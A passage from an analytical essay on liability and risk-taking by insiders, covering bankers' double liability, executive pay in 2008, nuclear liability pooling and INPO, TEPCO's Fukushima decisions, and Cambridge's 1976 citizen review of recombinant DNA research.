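The average effects are real but moderate. Even the protected bankers' banks made a profit over the five years, and their extra leverage in 1873 explains only about a tenth of the gap in performance. The rest presumably came from the loans they chose and how they handled the crisis. The figures are also limited evidence about harm to outsiders. Lower profits hurt the shareholders, including the president, and deposits fell because people withdrew their money, not because they lost it. The experiment shows that bankers took more risk when less of their household's property was exposed, but it does not measure what share of the losses fell on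 depositors.

### Whether liability discouraged good investments

Double liability could have made the bankers who faced it too timid. If so, businesses near protected bankers should have found it easier to pay for expensive equipment. Koudijs and colleagues checked which of 912 firms in the 1870 census of manufacturers had installed steam engines, which cost a lot up front. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference how much of that capital protected presidents controlled.

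This is reassuring, but the test is rough. It covers one technology and compares whole counties, without linking any firm to its own lender. Large towns had both more banks and more steam engines, so even the connection between banking and steam may have another cause. The test would also miss small, risky businesses that bankers' liability kept from starting. However, bankers without personal liability cut their lending more sharply after 1873, so local firms lost credit when they probably needed it most. In Waikar (2018), *Should Bankers Be Forced to Put Some Skin in the Game?*, Koudijs says it is still unclear how much liability would be right.

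The United States had largely abolished double liability by the end of 1933. Studies of the banks that faced it generally agree with the New England results. Mitchener and Richardson, whom Koudijs and colleagues cite, found that banks took on more leverage in states where shareholders could lose only their investment. Aldunate and colleagues found that such banks were more likely to fail in the Great Depression. These comparisons are less convincing because the states differed in other ways, while the New England study compares bankers in the same county who married at different times.

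### What executives lost in 2008

Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two large American investment banks, collapsed in 2008. Their chief executives each lost more than $900m on paper, measured from the peak share price in early 2007. Many commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged reckless decisions, since nobody would knowingly gamble away such a fortune.

In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) looked at how much the top five executives of each bank had already taken out. The sums are in January 2009 dollars and exclude salaries.

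| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327m | $164m |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | $1,106m | $850m |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | $29m | $0 |
| Total | $1,462m | $1,014m |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | $798m | $601m |
| Net gain | $664m | $413m |

Neither bank could reclaim the bonuses, although the profits that had justified them had disappeared. Both teams had also sold more shares before 2008 than they held at the end. Shareholders who had kept their shares since 2000 lost most of their money.

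But a net gain does not prove that gambling paid. The executives could have made money from careful banking, and they would have been far richer if their companies had survived. Some of the gain was pay for nine years of work. The chief executive of Bear Stearns gained only about $28m net over the whole period, roughly 8% of his original $360m. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since they would otherwise have sold all their shares. They argue only that people who can cash in each year's results have a reason to accept a higher chance of disaster at some unknown later date, whether or not these executives acted on it.

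*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied 98 financial companies and found that banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse in the crisis, the opposite of what would be expected if poor incentives had caused it. A chief executive's stake was the number of dollars he would gain from a 1% rise in the share price. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a shareholder return 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008. Larger cash bonuses and stock options made no clear difference.

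The chief executives also kept most of their shares. More than three quarters of them reported no sales in those two years, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any had secretly insured themselves against a fall in the share price. The executives lost an average of $31.5m each, though the median loss was about $5m. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives took risks they believed would benefit shareholders.

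The studies by Fahlenbrach and Stulz and by Bebchuk and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, although Bhagat and Bolton (2011) present them as rival explanations. Fahlenbrach and Stulz counted losses from the end of 2006, close to the peak, so their totals leave out whatever executives had cashed in earlier. Bebchuk and colleagues counted the earlier sales, but only at two banks that failed, with no successful bank for comparison.

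An executive whose interests match the shareholders' can still be a danger to everyone else. The owner in the worked example held all the bank's shares and still had good reason to gamble. The banks in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample had tangible shareholders' capital equal to only 6.7% of their assets, so lenders or taxpayers would bear any loss beyond that. Capital at the New England banks was nearly half of assets. Koudijs and colleagues cite Calomiris and Carlson's study of the crisis of 1893, which found that banks were less likely to fail when their managers owned more shares. They suggest that owning shares made those managers careful because banks borrowed less at the time and shareholders faced double liability.

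That explanation is plausible but unproven. The chief executives of 2008 may instead have misjudged the risk. In the model's terms, either s was low or q was too low, and the evidence from 2008 cannot distinguish between the two. The New England evidence does show that a low s alone can increase risk-taking.

### Deferred pay

Few governments would bring back double liability today, but several modern rules have part of the same effect. The simplest delays bankers' bonuses and cancels the unpaid part if things go wrong.

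Suppose the bank in the worked example owes its owner a deferred bonus that he loses if the bank fails. He refuses the gamble once the bonus is worth more than $6m, the same threshold as for his reachable property. The bonus has to be a fixed sum, because shares would also rise in value if the gamble succeeded, which would restore some of his reason to take the risk.

There is some evidence that this works. Koudijs and colleagues cite an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper in which loan officers making hypothetical lending decisions screened applicants more carefully, and chose safer loans, when defaults reduced their own pay. They also cite Wei and Yermack, who studied chief executives' pensions and other deferred pay. When companies outside finance first had to disclose these sums, share prices fell and bond prices rose at the companies that owed the most. Investors evidently expected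 those chief executives to be more cautious, which is good for lenders and can be bad for shareholders.

Bear Stearns and Lehman already made executives wait five years before selling most of the shares they received as pay. The wait had little effect on long-serving executives, because each year another old award became free to sell. Lehman also granted options that executives could exercise as soon as the share price passed certain levels, usually within a year.

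The important figure for a long-serving executive is therefore the total deferred pay outstanding at any one time. A banker who earns a deferred bonus of $10m every year has $50m at stake just after each new award if the bank pays each bonus in five equal parts, from the third year to the seventh. If the bank pays it in four equal parts over the first four years, the banker has $25m at stake.

In October 2025, British regulators cut the minimum deferral period for the most senior bankers' bonuses roughly in half, to four years, and allowed the first payment after one year instead of three. The old rules were stricter than those of other financial centers, and the regulators wanted to make London more competitive. Bankers may also demand higher pay if they have to wait longer for it. But the change reduces what a senior banker stands to lose from a risk that takes five or six years to go wrong,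 as many bad loans do.

### Clawback

Clawback means recovering a bonus that the banker has already received. Unlike canceling unpaid bonuses, it could have recovered the cash that executives took out of Bear Stearns and Lehman. Its weakness is usually that too few events trigger it. In 2018 Koudijs told Waikar that only clear wrongdoing triggered clawbacks.

The American rules have since become somewhat broader. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that makes listed companies recover executives' bonuses if the company has to correct its accounts and the bonuses depended on the wrong figures, even if the executives were not at fault. The rule does not apply when a bank reports a bet accurately and then loses it, because the accounts need no correction. It may also give executives another reason to avoid admitting an error, much as the protected bankers avoided loan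 write-downs that would have cost them a dividend. British rules come closer to covering lost bets because banks can also reclaim a bonus after a serious failure of risk management, but the bank still has to show that there was a failure and not just bad luck.

Money that has left the bank is also difficult to recover. According to VoxEU's *Bankers liability and risk taking*, Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, sold a $13.5m Florida house to his wife for $100 in 2009, at the height of public demands for lawsuits against bankers. The earlier New England laws did not protect property that a husband had transferred to his wife. A threat to reclaim $5m will also matter much less to a banker with $200m elsewhere, so the same rule can make some executives more careful than others.

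### Naming a responsible manager

After the 2008 crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers because responsibility was spread over so many committees. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, requires each bank to state in writing which senior manager is responsible for each important part of the business. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped this before the regime began, so regulators have to prove that they did not.

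This is liability for careless management, unlike double liability, under which a shareholder paid after a failure however careful he had been. The sums are also much smaller. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that did not work properly, and many were locked out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65m. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to ensure that the bank's supplier was ready.

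A fine of that size does little to raise a wealthy manager's return share, although losing a career may matter more. The regime may do more to correct the perceived probability, q. A manager who must show that she took reasonable steps has a reason to ask for bad news and record the answer, whereas DuPont held workshops on what not to write down. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behavior. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working, and a survey cannot show whether they make fewer bad loans. Testing that would require comparing otherwise similar managers inside and outside the regime, much as the New England weddings made it possible to compare bankers.

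In July 2025 the British government said it wanted to halve the regime's burden on firms. The regulators' first proposals were mostly procedural changes, such as giving firms more time to replace a senior manager who leaves unexpectedly, and would leave the basic duty in place.

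## Nuclear operators: capped liability, pooled insurance and mutual inspection

Double liability made New England's bankers more careful because they had property to lose. It would have much less effect on the owner of a nuclear reactor, because a severe accident can cost many times what the company is worth. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court might order. The United States makes all reactor owners contribute, up to a limit, after a severe accident at any reactor. Japan set no limit on an operator's liability, but its largest power company still could not pay for the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

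### A $2bn company and a $50bn accident

Shavell (1986) concluded in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that because a company cannot lose more than it owns, it may build a plant that does more expected harm than good, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

Suppose a company worth $2bn owns one reactor, and an accident would do $50bn of damage to outsiders. The chance of an accident over the reactor's remaining life is 0.1%. A backup generator on high ground would cost $10m and halve that chance. It would prevent $25m of expected damage to outsiders (0.05% of $50bn), so it is worth buying for society. But the company can lose at most $2bn, so the generator would cut its own expected loss by only $1m, and it does not buy one. Its return share, s, is 4%.

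Under strict liability, the company would need $20bn in assets before the generator paid for itself. Under a negligence rule, $10bn would be enough, because buying the generator could free the company from liability altogether. With only $2bn, it would have too little financial reason to buy the generator under either rule. Shavell found that negligence rules generally give companies with limited assets a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does.

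A law could make the company insure the full $50bn. The company would not do so voluntarily, because a fair premium would be $50m and 96% of that would cover losses it could never pay. If the insurer can check for the generator, it will charge $25m less when there is one, so the company will spend $10m to get the discount. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way, and the company loses even its original $1m incentive to buy the generator. Shavell's example of something hard to check is how well a utility trains its operators.

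He also considered other remedies. Requiring a minimum level of assets would shut out companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. How well safety rules work depends on how well the regulator knows what to require. Prison may deter people whose assets are too small for fines to matter, but it is costly to impose. The law can also extend liability to others who have money and some control over the company. The American system does something like this by making reactor owners pay for each other's accidents.

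### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to provide for victims of a nuclear accident and to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal safety regulator, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts for large reactors as of July 2025:

1. **Insurance.** The owner of each site must carry $500m of private liability insurance. The average premium is about $1.5m a year.
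2. **Later payments.** If the damage exceeds $500m, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158m per reactor. This provides another $15bn. According to the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, they pay in annual installments, and the amount rises with inflation every five years.
3. **Surcharge.** If that is still not enough, each owner may owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9m per reactor.
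4. **The cap.** The owners' liability ends there, at a total of just over $16bn. Congress must then consider whether further relief is needed, but it has not promised any particular sum.

The required primary insurance rose from $450m at the start of 2024. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023) explains that the Act requires owners to carry as much cover as private insurers offer, and the insurers had begun to offer more. In return for the cap, owners must waive most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). Victims have few other sources of compensation, since ordinary American property insurance excludes nuclear accidents. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

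After the $50bn accident in the example, the bill would be split as follows:

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5bn |
| The owner of the damaged reactor | $0.17bn |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | $15.6bn |
| Victims, or taxpayers if Congress agrees | $33.7bn |

Payouts for American accidents have never come near these sums. The worst accident was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs, which was within the $140m of private cover available, so the other owners owed nothing.

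### Why competitors inspect each other

An owner who neglects safety puts other companies' money at risk, since those companies would make about 99% of the later payments. Owners therefore have a reason to check on each other, and they are better at it than most insurers would be, because an engineer who has run a reactor can judge whether another plant's operators are well trained.

However, no single company has much reason to pay for inspection. The generator in the example would save the owner of any other reactor only $83,000 in expected payments (0.05% of $166m). It would save the 94 others $7.8m in total, so inspection is worthwhile if they share the cost.

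In December 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees described its first decade and a half in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The teams include staff from other companies, who watch the operators at work and interview managers. The plant then gets a confidential grade. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives everybody's grades, so they all knew which of their competitors ran plants badly.

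The later payments cannot have been the main motive for founding INPO, because they were then only $5m per reactor, and Congress did not increase them substantially until 1988. In Rees's account, the executives feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public and politicians against every reactor in the country. Each company could lose its whole nuclear business because of another company's mistake, and that loss would far exceed its share of the compensation.

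Financial incentives now play a larger part. Owners must also carry at least $1.06bn of insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up their own sites. The only provider is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own. It considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, which partly solves Shavell's problem of an insurer that cannot see how careful its customers are.

Embarrassment in front of peers does not always get managers to fix problems. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that management's recovery plans were inadequate, and the chief executive soon retired. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC, because managers who ignored their peers knew that the regulator could close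 the plant.

### Whether the inspections worked

American reactors became much more reliable after 1980. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to about one or fewer by the mid-1990s. The average reactor produced 56% of its maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000.

INPO's contribution to this is hard to measure because every American nuclear utility joined, leaving no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and expanded its program of inspectors based at the plants. Operators gained experience, and some poor performers closed, which raised the average.

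Owners also had a commercial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that output rose by about 10% at reactors affected by deregulation and consolidation, as utilities sold plants to independent power companies. In 2014 Catherine Hausman found that the sales did not make safety worse and may have improved it. But most of the sales came around 2000, after most of the fall in emergency shutdowns, so they cannot explain the early improvement. INPO and the stricter rules are better explanations, but their effects are hard to separate because they began at about the same time.

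Fewer emergency shutdowns may also be weak evidence that a catastrophe is less likely. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the corrosion in time.

INPO's detailed reports are confidential, so people who live near a plant cannot use its findings. A public-interest group sued to obtain reports that INPO had shared with the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. INPO argues that staff speak more openly when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. That may well be true, but confidentiality leaves residents relying on companies that share an interest in keeping the public calm.

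### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say the cap gives reactor owners free insurance for any damage above $16bn. In the example, $33.7bn of the damage is uncovered, and insuring against a 0.1% chance of it would cost about $34m at a fair price. Published estimates vary widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell valued the subsidy at about $22m a year per reactor, and in 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method and got about $2.3m. All such figures depend on how likely an extremely rare accident is, and nobody can measure that directly.

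World Nuclear News' *US nuclear liability premiums adjusted* quotes the American Nuclear Society's reply that the insurance comes "at no cost to the public or the government". This fairly describes who pays the premiums, but it leaves out who would bear a loss above the cap.

A better reply is that bankruptcy would limit the payments anyway. Victims of the $50bn accident could recover at most $2bn from the company without the Act, about an eighth of what they receive with it. Abolishing the cap would therefore achieve little unless Congress also made owners hold more assets or buy more insurance.

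But the Act does insulate the company that has the accident. Without the Act, the accident could cost the company everything it owned. The Act caps what it owes at $166m, so the generator saves the company only $83,000 in expected payments. The main financial deterrent left is the loss of the reactor. After Three Mile Island, cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1bn, roughly fourteen times what insurers paid to outsiders and their lawyers.

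The cap also limits what the industry as a whole has at stake. The generator would save all the owners and their insurers together about $8m in payments, which is still less than its price. INPO might insist on the generator anyway for fear of what an accident would do to the industry, but the liability rules alone would not justify buying it.

### Unlimited liability in Japan

In Japan a reactor's operator has unlimited liability for damage from an accident, regardless of fault. Before 2011 the law required it to arrange only ¥120bn of insurance or other security per site. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO expects compensation to reach ¥13.67tn, according to Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026). That is more than a hundred times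 the required security and over five times the company's net assets before the accident, which were about ¥2.5tn.

The government kept TEPCO in business with money supplied through a special fund, to which other nuclear operators also had to contribute. This was a form of pooling, but it gave the operators no reason to inspect each other before the accident. Japan's Board of Audit estimates that the state will recover its money in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, or 15 years later if TEPCO's share price stays where it is, according to *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026) on the news site 日本時事新聞.

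Strict liability helped the victims because they did not have to prove that TEPCO had been careless. Jiji Press's *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* reports that in September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90m to 103 people. The court held that the government was not liable, following a 2022 Supreme Court ruling that the accident might have happened even if regulators had intervened.

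### What TEPCO's executives heard

In 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts concluded that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. TEPCO's engineers applied this finding to the plant, and on June 10, 2008 they told Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, that a wave could reach 15.7 meters. The main buildings of the four reactors at greatest risk stood on ground 10 meters above the reference sea level.

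According to the Tokyo High Court's judgment, the meeting lasted more than an hour and a half, and the figure surprised everyone who had not already seen it. A wall alone would have had to rise about 10 meters above the existing ground to keep the water out. The engineers admitted that the panel had given no clear grounds for its view, but said that nobody could rule it out and that the plant would not pass its safety review unless TEPCO took it into account. Muto asked for more analysis and a list of the permits a breakwater would need. That July he decided to have a civil engineering society study the question first, and TEPCO had built no such defenses by March 2011.

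The panel's conclusion was disputed. Its parent body later graded its confidence in the location and the probability as C on a scale from A to D. The Cabinet Office had wanted to hold back the report and got a warning about its limits added to the preface. But seismologists who answered a 2004 survey gave an average weight of 60% to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench.

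### The cases against the executives

Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, but a panel of citizens forced a trial of Muto, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and former vice president Ichiro Takekuro. They faced up to five years in prison for professional negligence over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients who died after the evacuation. According to TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster*, their acquittal in 2019 depended on whether they could have predicted such a large tsunami.

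The campaign group CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* covers the appeals. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata's death in October 2024 ended the proceedings against him, and the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals on March 5, 2025.

TEPCO's shareholders brought a separate civil case on the company's behalf, so any damages would have gone to TEPCO. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives, including the three from the criminal trial, to pay ¥13.3tn (about $92bn). This was probably the largest award ever in a Japanese civil suit, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The court found that a fifth executive had also failed in his duty, but only from about July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

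The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on June 6, 2025. It weighed the harm of an accident against TEPCO's duty to supply electricity, and noted that the company's two Fukushima plants generated the equivalent of about 23% of demand in its area. The executives had to act only if a dangerous tsunami was foreseeable enough, and the court held that the panel's forecast was not "pressing data" that called for immediate measures, as MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

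Even if they win, TEPCO will recover only a tiny part of the money, because the executives are judgment-proof too. When Katsumata died, all but one of his heirs renounced their inheritance, and the remaining one accepted liability for his debts only up to the value of the estate.

### Did unlimited liability change what TEPCO did?

TEPCO's case suggests that unlimited liability did little by itself, but the company's limited assets may not have been the main reason. Estimates of the danger differed enormously. A 2004 study for TEPCO estimated the annual chance of a 10-meter wave at one of the reactors to be slightly below 1 in 100,000, or about 0.03% over thirty years. The earthquake panel's figures implied a roughly 6% chance of a major tsunami earthquake on any given stretch of the trench over thirty years. The chance of the worst wave at the plant would have been lower than 6%, because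 not every such earthquake would have produced one.

According to evidence at the criminal trial, a breakwater would have cost tens of billions of yen. Suppose it cost ¥50bn and would have prevented the ¥13.3tn loss that the District Court calculated. TEPCO could lose only its net assets of ¥2.5tn.

| Chance over thirty years | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to TEPCO | Worth ¥50bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
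| 0.03% | ¥4bn | ¥0.75bn | To neither |
| 1% | ¥133bn | ¥25bn | To society only |
| 6% | ¥800bn | ¥150bn | To both |

TEPCO's limited assets would have distorted the decision only if the perceived probability, q, was between about 0.4% and 2%. Executives who believed the lower estimate would have refused to build the breakwater even if they had counted all the harm to outsiders, and those who believed the panel's higher estimate would have built it to save the company. Therefore, q mattered more than the return share.

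Commissioning another study let TEPCO put off a large expense, and an executive who would have to pay for the breakwater out of that decade's budget had a reason to find the evidence unconvincing. The court record does not show whether this influenced Muto.

Other Japanese operators faced the same unlimited liability and responded differently. According to the papers for the June 2008 meeting, Japan Atomic Power was planning its defenses on the assumption that the panel was right, while Tohoku Electric intended to ask experts whether it could leave the panel's view out of its main calculations. An organization like INPO would have given each company a reason to ask why the others had reached a different conclusion. Japan's operators founded an organization modeled on INPO in 2012.

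## Scientists judging the hazards of their own experiments: Cambridge, 1976

In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms. Biologists disagreed about whether an altered microbe could escape and make people ill, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave the question to nine residents. Until then, the scientists who wanted to do the experiments had also set the safety rules.

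### Asilomar

The scientists had raised the alarm themselves. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment, one involving antibiotic resistance and the other animal viruses. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique.

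In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how recombinant DNA experiments could resume. They agreed to rank experiments by estimated hazard and match the precautions to the rank. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this plan into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, the strictest. The guidelines also called for weakened strains of microbes that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory.

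Unlike the insider in the first section's model, these researchers paused even though going ahead could have helped their careers. They may have cared about the public (a high w), but they would also have been the first to fall ill, and they had reason to fear that Congress would step in if they did nothing. They also published their doubts, which DuPont did not do, so other people could act on them.

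But Asilomar left the decision with the people who wanted to do the research. Scheffler's archival history, *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), notes that the NIH committee that wrote the guidelines was made up mostly of biomedical researchers. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation. In 1976 its members at MIT surveyed 150 technicians, students and others about laboratory safety. The survey drew attention to more ordinary problems, such as poor training and a lack of clean places to eat.

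### A laboratory in a crowded city

In February 1976 Harvard followed the city's permit procedure and placed a notice in the classified pages of a local newspaper. It announced a public meeting about plans to "renovate" space for research on cells, tumors, viruses and plasmids, but did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. The city manager saw no reason to get involved because nobody had raised a health issue, though the notice had given residents little basis for raising one.

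The plan became public because Harvard's biologists disagreed about it. Some of them invited a city councilor to watch the university's internal review, and in June a weekly newspaper put the dispute on its cover. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years over parking and buildings, called two public hearings. He asked the dean of Harvard's school of public health how he would feel if the laboratory were in Brookline, where the dean came from. The dean admitted he would sympathize with the mayor.

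After the second hearing, on July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time, reports that the moratorium covered only experiments at levels P3 and P4, though some histories describe it as a ban on all recombinant DNA work. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

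### How the board worked

Sullivan explained his choice of members in the City of Cambridge's (1976) letter establishing the board. Some people had advised him to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists. He rejected that too, because the dispute was among scientists and he doubted he could find a knowledgeable scientist without a settled view. He also saw a problem in letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest.

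Sullivan therefore appointed Cambridge residents from different walks of life and different parts of the city. They included a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a nurse, and a member of a neighborhood committee. The Harvard Crimson reported that he called them laymen, but two were doctors, one of them a specialist in infectious diseases. Another member, the Tufts University scholar Sheldon Krimsky, was aligned with Science for the People, according to Scheffler, so Sullivan had not excluded everyone connected to one side. But none of the nine worked with recombinant DNA.

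The board's task was limited to considering whether research at level P3 might harm public health in Cambridge and advising the city's health commissioner, who was also the board's first chairman. By January the board had eight members, and the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, led it. It could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval, ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and safety reports, and take questions from residents, but it could not forbid anything. Sullivan separately asked both universities to let the commissioner attend every meeting of their biohazard committees and to send him the minutes.

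Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took five, and the council extended the moratorium by three months. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, the members cross-examined experts for and against the research. They thought of themselves as a citizens' court. This method suited people who could not check the biology themselves, because each side's experts could point out what the other side had left out, and a layperson can often tell when a witness has avoided a question.

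The board's members also visited the scientists whose work they were judging. Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist, explained the planned work to them during a visit and later said in *From Controversy to Cure* that he thought they had "built a relationship". The visits probably left the board better informed, but they might also have made it harder for members to object. Sharp later co-founded Biogen, one of the first companies to use the technique.

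### The verdict and the ordinance

In January 1977 the board recommended allowing research at level P3 with more safeguards than NIH required, including health monitoring of laboratory workers. The Harvard Crimson reported that scientists who disagreed with each other, including George Wald and Matthew Meselson, praised Hayes and his colleagues.

Scheffler quotes the board's report on why its membership mattered. The members wrote that such decisions should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". They also described an "empathy factor", the worry that a ban would cost universities money or drive away researchers, and claimed it had never affected their deliberations. In the model's terms, they left out the insiders' benefit, b. That protected them from the universities' bias, but a panel that ignored every benefit would reject too much.

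The board's own standard was that the research must be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". That standard was probably impossible to meet in 1977, when the hazards were still uncertain. In practice the members seem to have applied the weaker test of whether the safeguards could limit any harm and reveal it early.

The council turned the recommendations into an ordinance in February 1977:

- It banned research at level P4.
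- It required strict conformity with the NIH guidelines. NIH itself could do little more than withhold money, while the city could enforce them as law.
- It created a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee the universities' own committees.
- It required those committees to include laboratory technicians as well as scientists, as the National Library of Medicine notes, and workers had to receive specific safety training.

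The last requirement dealt with people whom the Asilomar conference had largely overlooked. A technician washing glassware ran much of the same risk as a professor but had less say and little chance of scientific recognition.

These rules made work harder for some researchers. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and Nobel laureate, complained that Cambridge forbade research that NIH allowed. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert did important cloning work at a British military laboratory because he feared delays at home. The city's new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, accepted that biologists felt handicapped but was not very sympathetic. He thought that if they lacked organisms safe enough to work with, they had a good reason to create some.

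### Good judgment or a small hazard?

Recombinant DNA work in Cambridge caused no known outbreak of illness, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. This outcome is weak evidence for the board's judgment, because the research would probably have done no harm under the NIH guidelines alone. The city got a test of this in 1978, when the council accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another one. By spring 1979 the Biohazards Committee had lost too many members to function. The repeal came to light in 1980, when Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory. Until then, the universities followed the NIH guidelines without the extra local safeguards, and no harm resulted.

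It is fairer to judge the board by what it could know at the time. Suppose its members had put the chance of a serious outbreak at 1% and the damage at $1bn, for an expected harm of $10m. If the moratorium and safeguards cost $2m, they were worthwhile as long as they removed at least a fifth of the risk. These figures are invented, but they show that the caution could have been sensible even though the hazard turned out to be tiny.

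The board members' questions are better evidence. When the city recalled the board in 1980 to consider Biogen, the board learned that many nearby buildings drained into wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Nobody could say whether Biogen's laboratory would use them. A committee of molecular biologists in Washington probably would not have asked about the pipes. Biogen promised to sterilize its waste before releasing it, but in June 1982 one of its technicians poured five gallons of genetically altered bacteria down a sink. The company said the bacteria were not dangerous, and they probably weren't, but this was the kind of accident the board had asked about.

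The board's verdict is also some evidence that people exposed to a risk will not always refuse it, since its members had little to gain from the research and still approved it. Residents of neighboring Somerville reacted differently in 1981, when about 200 of them came to discuss a laboratory planned by another company, the Genetics Institute. The city would not issue a permit, and the company gave up on the site. The difference may be because Somerville's residents had not heard five months of evidence, as the Cambridge board had, and because their city had no universities already doing such work.

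Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance created a business-friendly environment that anchored biotechnology in Cambridge. Scheffler found support for this in Biogen's internal papers. One executive preferred Cambridge because the dispute over the research was finished there, while the surrounding towns were unpredictable. Biogen also helped revive and rewrite the ordinance. It objected to annual permit renewals because the city could shut down an expensive plant at any renewal, and the council settled for annual inspections.

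However, Biogen's scientists also insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, and the industry grew quickly in California under looser rules. The ordinance probably had more effect on whether a company chose Cambridge or a neighboring city than on whether the industry came to Massachusetts.

The companies brought Cambridge benefits as well as risks, which gave the city less reason to look for problems. In 1981 Vellucci cast the only vote against extending the ordinance to private firms, because he thought such work did not belong in a city of 100,000 people. The following year, according to the Genetics Institute's chief executive, Vellucci told him privately that he would "roast" the company at the hearing but wanted it to come because of the jobs and taxes it would bring.

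In 2023 the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* reported that residents felt protected by the process and that recent disputes over laboratories were about nuisances and housing. The residents' trust may be well earned, but the department was describing its own work.

### Physicists and their colliders

Cambridge could find reviewers who had no part in the research, but the best-known safety reviews of particle colliders came from physicists. In 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started smashing gold nuclei together in a collider called RHIC, some people feared that the collisions might create a strangelet. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that, with the wrong properties, could convert everything it touched into more of itself and destroy the Earth.

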